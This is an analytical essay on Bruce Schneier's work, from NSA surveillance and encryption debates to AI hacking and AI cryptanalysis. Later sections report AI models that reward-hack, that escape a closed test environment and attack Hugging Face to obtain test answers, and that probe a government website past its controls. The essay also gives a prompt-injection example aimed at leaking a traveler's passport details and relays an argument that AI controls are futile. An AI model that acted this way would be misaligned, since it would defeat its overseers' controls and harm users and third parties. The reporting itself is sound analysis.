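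In October Schneier described in *The Guardian* how the NSA attacked Tor users. The agency could not reliably identify them through Tor itself, so it exploited their browsers. Its servers, placed at central points on the Internet, answered a user's request before the real website could and sent the browser to a page that infected the computer.

### Data and Goliath

In *Data and Goliath* (2015), Schneier argues that corporate and government surveillance reinforce each other. Companies record what people do to sell advertising. Governments demand, buy or secretly copy those records, which gives governments a reason not to restrict the collection.

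Much of the book concerns metadata, the records of who contacted whom and when. A later paper, *AI and Spying* (Schneier, 2026), explained its importance with the example of a private detective. A detective who follows you can report where you went, whom you met and what you bought, which may reveal as much as bugging your home to hear what you say.

The government still gets personal data from companies, as he described. In *25 Years of Mass Surveillance Is Enough*, Schneier and Cohn (2026) cite the FBI director's testimony that the bureau buys information about Americans from data brokers and plans to continue. Agencies don't need a warrant to buy data, so limiting government surveillance does little unless the law also limits what companies collect.

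### Was bulk collection worth it?

The agencies' strongest argument for keeping everyone's phone records is that nobody knows in advance whose records will matter. When investigators identify a new suspect, they can find out whom he called last year only if somebody kept the records. The government argued in secret that all Americans' phone records were therefore "relevant" to terrorism investigations, as The New York Review of Books explained. Supporters often cited Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the September 11 hijackers, who had called a known al-Qaeda number in Yemen from San Diego.

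In January 2015, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, supported part of this case. It found that no software could fully replace bulk collection for answering questions about the past. But the committee was studying technical alternatives and did not judge whether those answers justified collecting the data.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, had done so a year earlier. NSA analysts began with a suspicious phone number and could follow its calls outward three steps. The Board calculated that if every number has 75 new contacts, the third step alone reaches 75³, or about 420,000 numbers. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In al-Mihdhar's case, the agencies already knew about the number in Yemen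 and could have traced its calls without collecting everyone else's. The Board also concluded, by three to two, that the law did not authorize the program.

Schneier had long made a different argument, based on false alarms. If a computer scans a trillion events a year for signs of ten real plots and wrongly flags only 1% of the innocent ones, it produces ten billion false alarms, or a billion for each plot. This argument is strong against looking for unknown terrorists by pattern, but weaker against the phone program, where analysts started from a number they already suspected.

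The Board judged a second program much more favorably in July 2014. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the NSA obtain the communications of targeted foreigners abroad from American companies. The Board found the program valuable and counted about thirty cases in which it gave investigators their first lead on unknown terrorists or plots. A law professor who had served on President Obama's surveillance review group defended the program as a reasonable and lawful response to changing technology (Swire, 2015).

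Schneier and Cohn maintain that officials have never shown that mass surveillance stopped attacks they could not otherwise have prevented. That is fair for the phone records. It is too sweeping for Section 702, which turned up thirty cases, unless ordinary warrants would have found them too, and nobody has shown that they would.

In 2015 an appeals court rejected the government's reading of the law, and Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' call records with the USA Freedom Act. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA had to request specific ones. The NSA ended this narrower program in 2019. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board later reported that the program had cost $100 million over four years and had twice given the FBI information it did not already have.

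### Should the police have a key?

The FBI's director, James Comey, also wanted access to encrypted data. *The Ongoing Crypto Wars* (Preneel, 2026) quotes a 2014 speech in which he asked for a "front door" with clear legal rules, not a secret back door. His case is easy to sympathize with when the police have a suspect's phone and a judge's approval to search it, but nobody can read it, not even the manufacturer. Officials call such encryption "warrant-proof" and say it can also hide the sexual abuse of children from the companies whose services carry the evidence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* (2025).

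Schneier and fourteen other security experts, including Diffie, argued against guaranteed police access to encrypted messages in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015). Modern messaging programs make a fresh key for each conversation and then delete it, so a thief who breaks in later cannot read old messages. A system that guarantees police access has to keep a key that still opens them. Whoever holds those keys becomes a target for foreign spy agencies, and the extra machinery adds flaws. A company that opens messages for the US government will also struggle to refuse the Chinese government.

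Later events support the worry about targets. In 2024, Chinese hackers broke into American phone companies and reached systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. US officials then advised people to use encrypted messaging.

Schneier also doubted that a mandate would work. With Kathleen Seidel and Saranya Vijayakumar, he compiled a list of at least 865 encryption products, about two-thirds of them from outside the United States, as The Intercept reported in *New Survey Suggests U.S. Encryption Ban Would Just Send Market Overseas* (2016). A careful criminal could therefore switch to a foreign product, though a mandate would still catch some of those who use whatever comes with the phone.

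A group at Harvard's Berkman Center that included Schneier offered the police some reassurance by pointing out that fitness trackers, fridges and other connected devices were creating plenty of new evidence, according to The Intercept's *Is Law Enforcement Going Dark Because of Encryption?* (2016). This argument is in tension with *Data and Goliath*, since Schneier wants the law to restrict much of that data. If he got both strong encryption and those restrictions, the police would lose some evidence, and he would have to defend that loss as justified.

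Even so, Schneier has the stronger argument about keys. The Clipper chip of the 1990s had the kind of front door for police that Comey wanted, and in 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze found a way to use the chip without giving police access. Schneier would test any cipher by having outsiders try to break it, and no government has since published a complete design that has passed that test.

### Click Here to Kill Everybody

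By 2018 Schneier was at least as worried about the security of machines as about the security of messages. A burglar has to pick ordinary locks one at a time, but a flaw in a computerized lock can open every lock of that model, which Schneier calls a class break. In 2015 two researchers took control of a moving Jeep over the Internet, including control of its transmission, and Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. *Click Here to Kill Everybody* (2018) argues that people tolerated insecure software when it mostly threatened their data, but that flaws in cars, medical devices and power plants can kill.

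Schneier did not expect the market to fix this. Suppose a repair would cost a manufacturer $2 million and save other people $50 million. If the manufacturer pays for none of the damage, it saves money by leaving the flaw alone. If a court or regulator makes it pay even a tenth, or $5 million, the repair is cheaper. He proposed minimum standards, liability for manufacturers and a new federal agency with technical expertise.

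Adam Thierer, then at the free-market Mercatus Center, had argued against this approach in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). In his view, companies should be free by default to try new technologies, and society should deal with harms as they appear, partly through ordinary lawsuits. Rules written in advance can lock in current methods and burden small companies more than large ones. Schneier answers that buyers cannot tell a secure camera from an insecure one, and that the victims are often not the buyers. That defeats the idea that customers will demand security, but not Thierer's warning about badly written rules. Regulation also costs money. When the United States restricted foreign-made home routers in 2026, Schneier wrote that "Security is never free, but policy determines who pays for it" and expected American routers to be more expensive.

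Several governments have since passed laws of the kind he wanted:

- California has required "reasonable" security features in connected devices since 2020.
- A US law of December 2022 makes manufacturers of connected medical devices show regulators how they will find and fix flaws.
- Britain banned easily guessed default passwords on consumer devices in 2024.
- The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted the same year, requires secure design and security updates for most products with software, with most duties due to start in December 2027.
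- A new EU directive treats software as a product for which manufacturers are liable, and gives member states until December 9, 2026 to write this into national law.

The United States still has no general federal law on the security of connected products. The main European requirements have not yet taken effect, so there is little evidence about whether they work or what they cost.

### Harvard and the advocacy boards

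Schneier became a fellow of the Berkman Center (now Berkman Klein) in 2013, the year he left BT, and did the encryption survey there. He is also an adjunct lecturer in public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which litigates and campaigns for civil liberties online, announced on June 28, 2013 that Schneier had joined its board. The first Snowden stories had appeared only weeks earlier, and EFF (2013) said his insight was particularly important as the public learned more about NSA surveillance. In July 2016, the Tor Project's directors handed over to a new board that included Schneier, Blaze and Cindy Cohn (The Tor Project, 2016). Schneier also joined the board of Access Now, an international digital rights group, and the advisory board of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which gave him its lifetime achievement award in 2015.

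He appears to still hold most of these posts. The October 2026 newsletter calls him "Fellow and Lecturer, Harvard Kennedy School", and the July issue lists Berkman Klein, EFF, Access Now and EPIC. His place on the Tor board is less certain, because the July issue includes it but the *About Bruce Schneier* page of Schneier on Security omitted it in February.

### Inrupt

Schneier joined Inrupt in the summer of 2019 as chief of security architecture. The company sells software based on Solid, a system that Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, designed to give people control of their data. Each person's phone, computer and other devices write their data to a store called a "pod", and the owner decides who may see which parts. In *Entries Tagged "Inrupt"*, Schneier explained that an insurer might get the fitness records but not the vacation photos.

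Schneier expected most people to let a company run their pod, as they do with e-mail. But they could move it to another company, as they can a phone number, and he thought this would give them much more power. Being able to move pods would help less with surveillance than with lock-in, so people would still need privacy law to protect their data. An insurer that has read someone's fitness records can copy them, and if it refuses to sell a policy without them, the owner has little choice but to share them.

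Adoption of Solid has been slower than Schneier hoped. In 2020 he said it had "a very good chance" of becoming the common language for data from connected devices, and Inrupt named Britain's National Health Service among its first customers. In 2024, when Inrupt announced a digital wallet based on Solid, he noted that hundreds of wallets existed but shared no standard.

Schneier's website listed his job at Inrupt in February 2026, and his newsletter still listed it in July. The December version of his *50- and 100-Word Biographies* mentions only Harvard and the University of Toronto, but it also omits all his boards, so it is not good evidence that he has left Inrupt.

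### A week of outages

In November 2026, computer failures hit Microsoft, Apple, United Airlines, several banks, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and a classified NSA network within about a week. Many people suspected a cyberattack. In *Recent Outages Have Economic Causes*, first published in *The Guardian* on November 20, Schneier (2026) argued that the failures were unrelated but reflected the same economic problem. Backup systems and repairs cost money now and bring in no revenue, so companies under pressure for quick profits cut them. When something breaks, much of the harm falls on travelers stuck in airports and customers who cannot get their money.

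Here Schneier applied his argument about insecure cameras to ordinary breakdowns. He proposed the same remedy, regulation with meaningful fines, together with strict antitrust enforcement so that fewer people depend on any one company. He conceded that this would be hard in the United States, where "monied interests" have so much influence over legislation.

The explanation fits some of his examples better than others. An airline or a bank can raise its profits by skimping on backups, but the FAA and the NSA have no shareholders. If they neglect their systems, the cause is more likely to be their budgets or their management, which fines and antitrust law would do little to fix.

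## How the security career led to AI and democracy

By 2021 Schneier had spent years asking for new laws. But people search laws for gaps just as they search software for flaws. In the essay *The Coming AI Hackers*, he asked what would happen when AI did the searching.

### Loopholes as hacks

Schneier uses "hack" broadly, for anything that follows a system's rules but defeats their purpose. On this view, the tax code is like a program that takes in facts about someone's income and produces a tax bill, and its bugs are loopholes. In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, Schneier (2026) describes the accountants and attorneys who exploit these loopholes for profit as hackers.

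Another of his examples is gerrymandering, drawing election districts to favor one party. Suppose a state has 20 Red voters and 30 Blue ones, and its rules require five districts of ten voters each. A Red mapmaker could put six Reds and four Blues in each of three districts, and one Red and nine Blues in each of the other two. Red would then win three of the five seats with 40% of the votes. The map obeys the rules because the districts are equal in size and every vote counts once, but the smaller party controls the legislature.

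Schneier asked whether an AI could discover gerrymandering by itself. In this tiny state, it easily could. A program told to maximize Red's seats would try different maps until it found one like this, even if its instructions never mentioned gerrymandering. Real politics is much harder to search, and in 2021 Schneier thought it would be "a long time" before AI could model people well enough to invent new ways of hacking a legislature.

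Schneier saw two dangers. Someone might feed the world's tax codes to an AI and ask for profitable loopholes, or an AI might find a hack while doing an ordinary job. Researchers call the second kind reward hacking. One researcher tried to teach a robot vacuum cleaner not to bump into things, and the vacuum learned to drive backward because it had no sensors in the back.

Schneier considers the second danger worse because people may never notice it. In 2015 Volkswagen was caught selling cars whose software detected emissions tests and behaved differently during them. Its engineers knew they were cheating. An AI told to maximize performance and pass the test might find the same trick, and the engineers would be pleased with the result because they wouldn't know it came from cheating.

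Sanders and Schneier (2021), in *Machine Learning Featurizations for AI Hacking of Political Systems*, worked out what data an AI would need to hack a legislature. They represent it as a network in which each point is a person or organization, such as a senator or a lobbyist, and each line is a relationship, with numbers for things like how often the two talk. A model trained on past votes could then help an attacker in several ways:

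- It could guess a legislator's unstated position from the positions of those nearby in the network.
- It could estimate whether a bill would be more likely to pass if two particular people started talking.
- It could infer that two people are secretly in contact because they keep acting alike, which might be useful for blackmail.

They hoped that describing such a system would help others prepare for it, and did not set out to build one. Much of what they describe, such as finding a senator who might change sides, is faster lobbying and not a hack in Schneier's sense, because it doesn't defeat the purpose of a legislature. The closest thing to a hack is searching the network for patterns that reliably produce a certain outcome. They thought this was the most likely way for an AI to discover gerrymandering.

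In *A Hacker's Mind* (2023), Schneier applied the idea of hacking to finance, sports and law, and argued that the rich and powerful are the most successful hackers because they can hire experts to find loopholes and then lobby to keep them legal. Lobbying makes his definition harder to apply, because a hack is supposed to be something the system's designers did not want. If a lobbyist gets an exemption written into a tax bill, at least some of the designers wanted it.

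Legislators could also use AI to check a draft for loopholes and close them before voting on it. Whether AI helps legislators more than lobbyists depends largely on who controls it.

### Who controls the AI

In the 2023 lecture *AI and Trust*, Schneier returned to trust, the subject of *Liars and Outliers*. People trust a friend because they know the friend's character, but they trust an airline because laws and inspections make it behave. He argued that people often confuse these two kinds of trust, and that a chatbot that talks like a friend makes the mistake easier. A company could use that trust to steer someone toward a hotel that pays it a commission. Schneier concluded that governments should regulate the companies behind AI and build public AI, meaning models developed under public control for public benefit.

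*Rewiring Democracy* (2025), written with Nathan Sanders, is more hopeful about what AI can do in politics. In *Reclaiming AI for the Public Good*, Schneier (2026) lists some of the uses the book covers: AI could help more people run for office, make legislators less dependent on lobbyists, and help citizens deliberate. He adds that he could write an equally detailed account of AI supporting authoritarianism. He says the outcome depends "mostly on the economic system", and he thinks large technology companies are currently making most of the choices.

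The two have followed the book with essays in *The Renovator*. *Rewiring Democracy Series on The Renovator* (Schneier, 2026) lists the first four, which cover the Japanese party Team Mirai, the Swiss AI model Apertus, the civic technologists of Open Knowledge Brazil, and civic AI in Scotland. A fifth covers the use of AI in writing a constitution for the US Virgin Islands.

Team Mirai grew out of a campaign by Takahiro Anno, a software engineer who ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 as an independent. An independent candidate can't meet many voters, so Anno's team built an AI avatar that answered 8,600 questions about his platform in 17 days on a continuous livestream. Anno also put the platform on GitHub, a site where programmers suggest changes to one another's code, so that voters could propose edits. He came fifth among 56 candidates, and the next year he founded Team Mirai and won a seat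 in the upper house of Japan's parliament.

His campaign is good evidence that AI can help an outsider reach voters, but weaker evidence that AI improves democracy. Some of the attention probably came from the novelty, and the number of answers doesn't show whether voters understood the issues any better.

The political scientist David Altman argued in January 2026 that AI in political participation undermines democracy. Schneier gave one reason to worry in a July column listed in *Essays* (Schneier, 2026), where he suggested asking whether a task is more like work or the gym. Moving heavy things with a forklift makes sense at work, but having a robot lift your weights at the gym defeats the purpose.

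Drafting a bill is mostly work in this sense. Arguing with neighbors about it is closer to the gym, because people learn what others want and sometimes change their minds. AI could be valuable if it helped more people join the argument, but they would lose much of that benefit if it argued for them. The objection therefore applies more to the book's hopes for deliberation than to its hopes for courts and legislators.

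Schneier wants to make AI companies liable for harm, break up monopolies, tax and regulate the industry, and build public AI. In August 2026, he and Sanders argued that the United States should nationalize OpenAI and Anthropic if the markets reject them. Public ownership would give more power over AI to the same government they had criticized in June for not being open enough about its own 3,611 current or planned uses of AI. In July, Schneier had also called the administration "capricious".

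Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center released the AI model Apertus in 2025, and published both its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and the details of its training data. Outsiders can inspect it without trusting the Swiss government, much as they can inspect a published cipher. Inspection doesn't give them a say in how officials use the model, which still depends on law and elections.

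### The extinction question

Schneier has never said that AI is likely to wipe out humanity. In *Click Here to Kill Everybody* (2018), he called fear of AI "a mirror of our own society" and said he was less worried about AI than about the technologies leading up to it. Most of the dangers of driverless cars, for example, already existed in Internet-connected cars with drivers.

In May 2023 Schneier signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The headlines surprised him, and on June 1 he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He explained that he had paid attention to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, which he thought was about right, when he should have focused on the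 word "extinction". He also resolved to stop signing group statements.

That September, he wrote in an opinion piece, *AI Wars Have Three Factions and They All Crave Power* (Schneier, 2023), that there was "no shortage of researchers and industry titans" warning about AI's destructive power. So some longtime readers were surprised in 2025 when he endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Schneier called it a "sober but highly readable book on the very real risks of AI" and added that "both skeptics and believers need to understand the authors' arguments".

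Schneier's endorsement is poor evidence that he had changed his mind. It contains no claim that the arguments are right, and someone who thinks AI belongs in the same category as nuclear war could have written it without expecting extinction.

The 2023 post also repeated a prediction from the 2018 book that people would see any new security risks coming "long before they get here". That prediction is hard to reconcile with another passage in the post, where Schneier agreed with three other writers, including the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, that runaway AI would require a scientific advance nobody could anticipate.

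In July 2026, two OpenAI models taking a test of hacking ability broke out of a closed environment with no Internet access and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the test answers. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, report that details of many other cases surfaced over two weeks around the start of September. Some of those cases had happened in May and June.

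The prediction was half right. Schneier had described this kind of behavior in 2021, and OpenAI expected enough trouble to isolate the models. But the warning did not prevent the attack, and the public learned of several incidents only months later. As Schneier would probably point out, the incidents may themselves be early warnings of something worse, since according to the 2018 passage, merely annoying machines would come before dangerous ones.

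### Genies and the case against controls

Schneier compares these agents to genies, which grant a wish as worded, not as intended. People never state every condition of a request. Someone who asks a friend for coffee doesn't have to add that the friend shouldn't snatch it from a stranger. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) discussed a case in which British government testers had published their exact instructions. He concluded that the models had broken no rules but "found loopholes in the rules".

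Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan proposed measuring the problem with a "genie coefficient," which is how far an agent's actions drift from what the person meant (*AIs as Modern Genies*). *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (Schneier, 2026) gives the example of two agents that both cut someone's phone bill, one by finding a cheaper plan and the other by canceling the service. A test that checks only the bill would give them the same score. The coefficient would separate them, but somebody has to decide what the customer meant, and people will sometimes disagree.

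In *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior*, Schneier (2026) objects to saying that AI has "gone rogue", because the phrase takes responsibility away from whoever gave the instructions, often an AI company. He is also much more worried about human hackers using AI than about AI acting on its own. He thinks the press exaggerated an incident in which OpenAI agents got around the controls on an Australian government website, since the file they took was already public. But the agents had also probed the site for flaws they could exploit, which is wrong even if the site holds nothing secret.

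Schneier wrote two essays about slowing AI down in the summer of 2026. After the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable model in June, *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (Schneier, 2026) said that a delay "might be useful" if the world used the time to agree on what to do, but that no mechanism for this existed. By the end of July he was more pessimistic. *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier, 2026) called all attempts at control "futile", including export controls, kill switches and pausing AI research. He argued that most of these measures apply in only one country and that free Chinese models are at most a few months behind.

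He preferred to give defenders the best AI available. Hugging Face's experience supports his case. When the company tried to analyze the attack, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to help because of their restrictions on hacking, so it had to use a Chinese model.

But "futile" is too strong. Schneier had written in June that the companies with early access to Anthropic's Mythos model used it to find and fix many flaws in their own software. A few months' head start helps them, even if attackers get similar AI afterward. He wrote both essays before September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and he does not appear to have responded to it publicly.

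### Toronto and integrity

Schneier spent the 2025–26 academic year at the University of Toronto's Munk School, where he ran a reading group on AI security and taught cybersecurity policy. In July 2026 he said he was teaching at both Harvard and the Munk School.

Much of Schneier's recent security work concerns integrity, the property that data and processing are correct and that nobody has improperly altered them. Suppose an AI agent is booking a trip and reads a web page with a hidden instruction to send the traveler's passport details to a stranger. Encryption protects the whole page on its way to the agent, including the hidden instruction. The agent needs a way to tell which text to obey, and Schneier says there is no technical way to verify an AI system's integrity.

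Schneier also uses "integrity" more broadly. What he calls "integrous AI" would respect the unstated limits on a task. An agent could violate those limits, for example by canceling a phone plan to save money, while working exactly as its makers built it and without any tampering, so a defense against hidden instructions would not fix the problem.

### AI codebreaking

In *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* (June 2026), Schneier looked back on his old warning that cryptography cannot solve most network security problems. A month later, Anthropic's AI model Mythos was finding flaws in cryptography itself, with new attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a version of AES with fewer rounds than the real cipher. Schneier called these "early results" but "something to watch" in *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026).

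The attack on HAWK cut its effective key size in half, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*. If a break was supposed to take 2^128 steps, it would now take 2^64, about 18 quintillion times fewer. The AES result is less alarming because it applies to a version with fewer rounds than the full cipher, as did Kelsey's attack on three rounds of Blowfish.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, discussed both attacks in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026). In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Green saw an advantage in the timing because the world was just moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers, and AI could test the new methods before everyone depended on them. That advantage would disappear if AI broke all the hard problems that cryptography relies on.

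By October, Green was writing pessimistically about AI vastly outperforming people at breaking both main kinds of cipher: symmetric ciphers like AES, where both sides share a secret key, and public-key cryptography, which lets strangers agree on a key over an open line. In *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis*, Schneier (2026) said he was more optimistic because he had "stronger faith in the over-engineering cryptographers tend to do". Designers use more rounds and longer keys than the known attacks require, so an attack can improve considerably before it becomes a practical threat.

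On November 30, as rumors of a breakthrough spread, *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* (Schneier, 2026) gave his reasons in more detail. He quoted the former Bletchley Park codebreaker Ian Cassels, who called cryptography "a mixture of mathematics and muddle". Symmetric ciphers are mostly muddle, with little structure for a mathematician to exploit, and designers can easily add more muddle. Public-key systems depend on cleaner mathematics. Schneier expected the new lattice systems to be the easiest of these to break, because people had studied them for the shortest time. He expected RSA to be the hardest and elliptic curves (the basis of much current encryption) to fall somewhere in between.

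Schneier thought people could manage without public-key cryptography if it failed. Two people could assemble a shared key from pieces supplied by five different servers, for example, so that a spy would have to compromise all five.

The same day, Anthropic published an AI-discovered attack on the mathematical problems behind some lattice systems. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and the systems' security depends on certain problems about distances in the grid being hard to solve. The attack requires a quantum computer, and Privacy International's *Mathematics, cryptography and AI* describes it as, in theory, a new way to break two forms of post-quantum cryptography. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of experts, found in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack does not break the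 US standards, but expected it to improve.

Schneier was right that lattices were vulnerable and that a major mathematical result does not necessarily break real systems. Green can point out that an AI found an attack human experts had missed for years. The attack also weakens the argument from over-engineering, because its quasi-polynomial running time grows far more slowly than exponentially as the problem gets larger.

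Suppose, as a simplification, that an attack takes n^(log₂ n) steps for a problem of size n. When n is 1,024, the attack takes 2^100 steps, and doubling n raises that only to 2^121. If the work grew exponentially from the same starting point, doubling n would raise it to 2^200. Longer keys therefore add much less security against this kind of attack than against an exponential one. This does not apply to symmetric ciphers, where Schneier's case is strongest.

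He had also underestimated AI's mathematical ability. In August, three months before the lattice attack, he and the mathematician Kasra Rafi wrote that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians".

In early December the NSA advised an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography for national security systems. Schneier (2026) writes in *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that this surprised him, because newer algorithms should be easier for AI to attack. In another document, the NSA told agencies to look for systems using certain elliptic curves. Schneier inferred that someone had broken those curves, which would likely explain the advice. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, reports that the advice followed unpublished findings by OpenAI and Anthropic, separate from the lattice papers.

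US officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat", and Schneier thought panic was unwarranted, although the matter seemed "real and important". If his inference is correct, AI has done more practical damage to elliptic curves than to lattices. Three days earlier, he had predicted the reverse. He quotes the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, who noticed that the NSA now also allows a hybrid of an elliptic curve and a lattice system, which an attacker would have to break both parts of to defeat. The NSA had previously advised against this.
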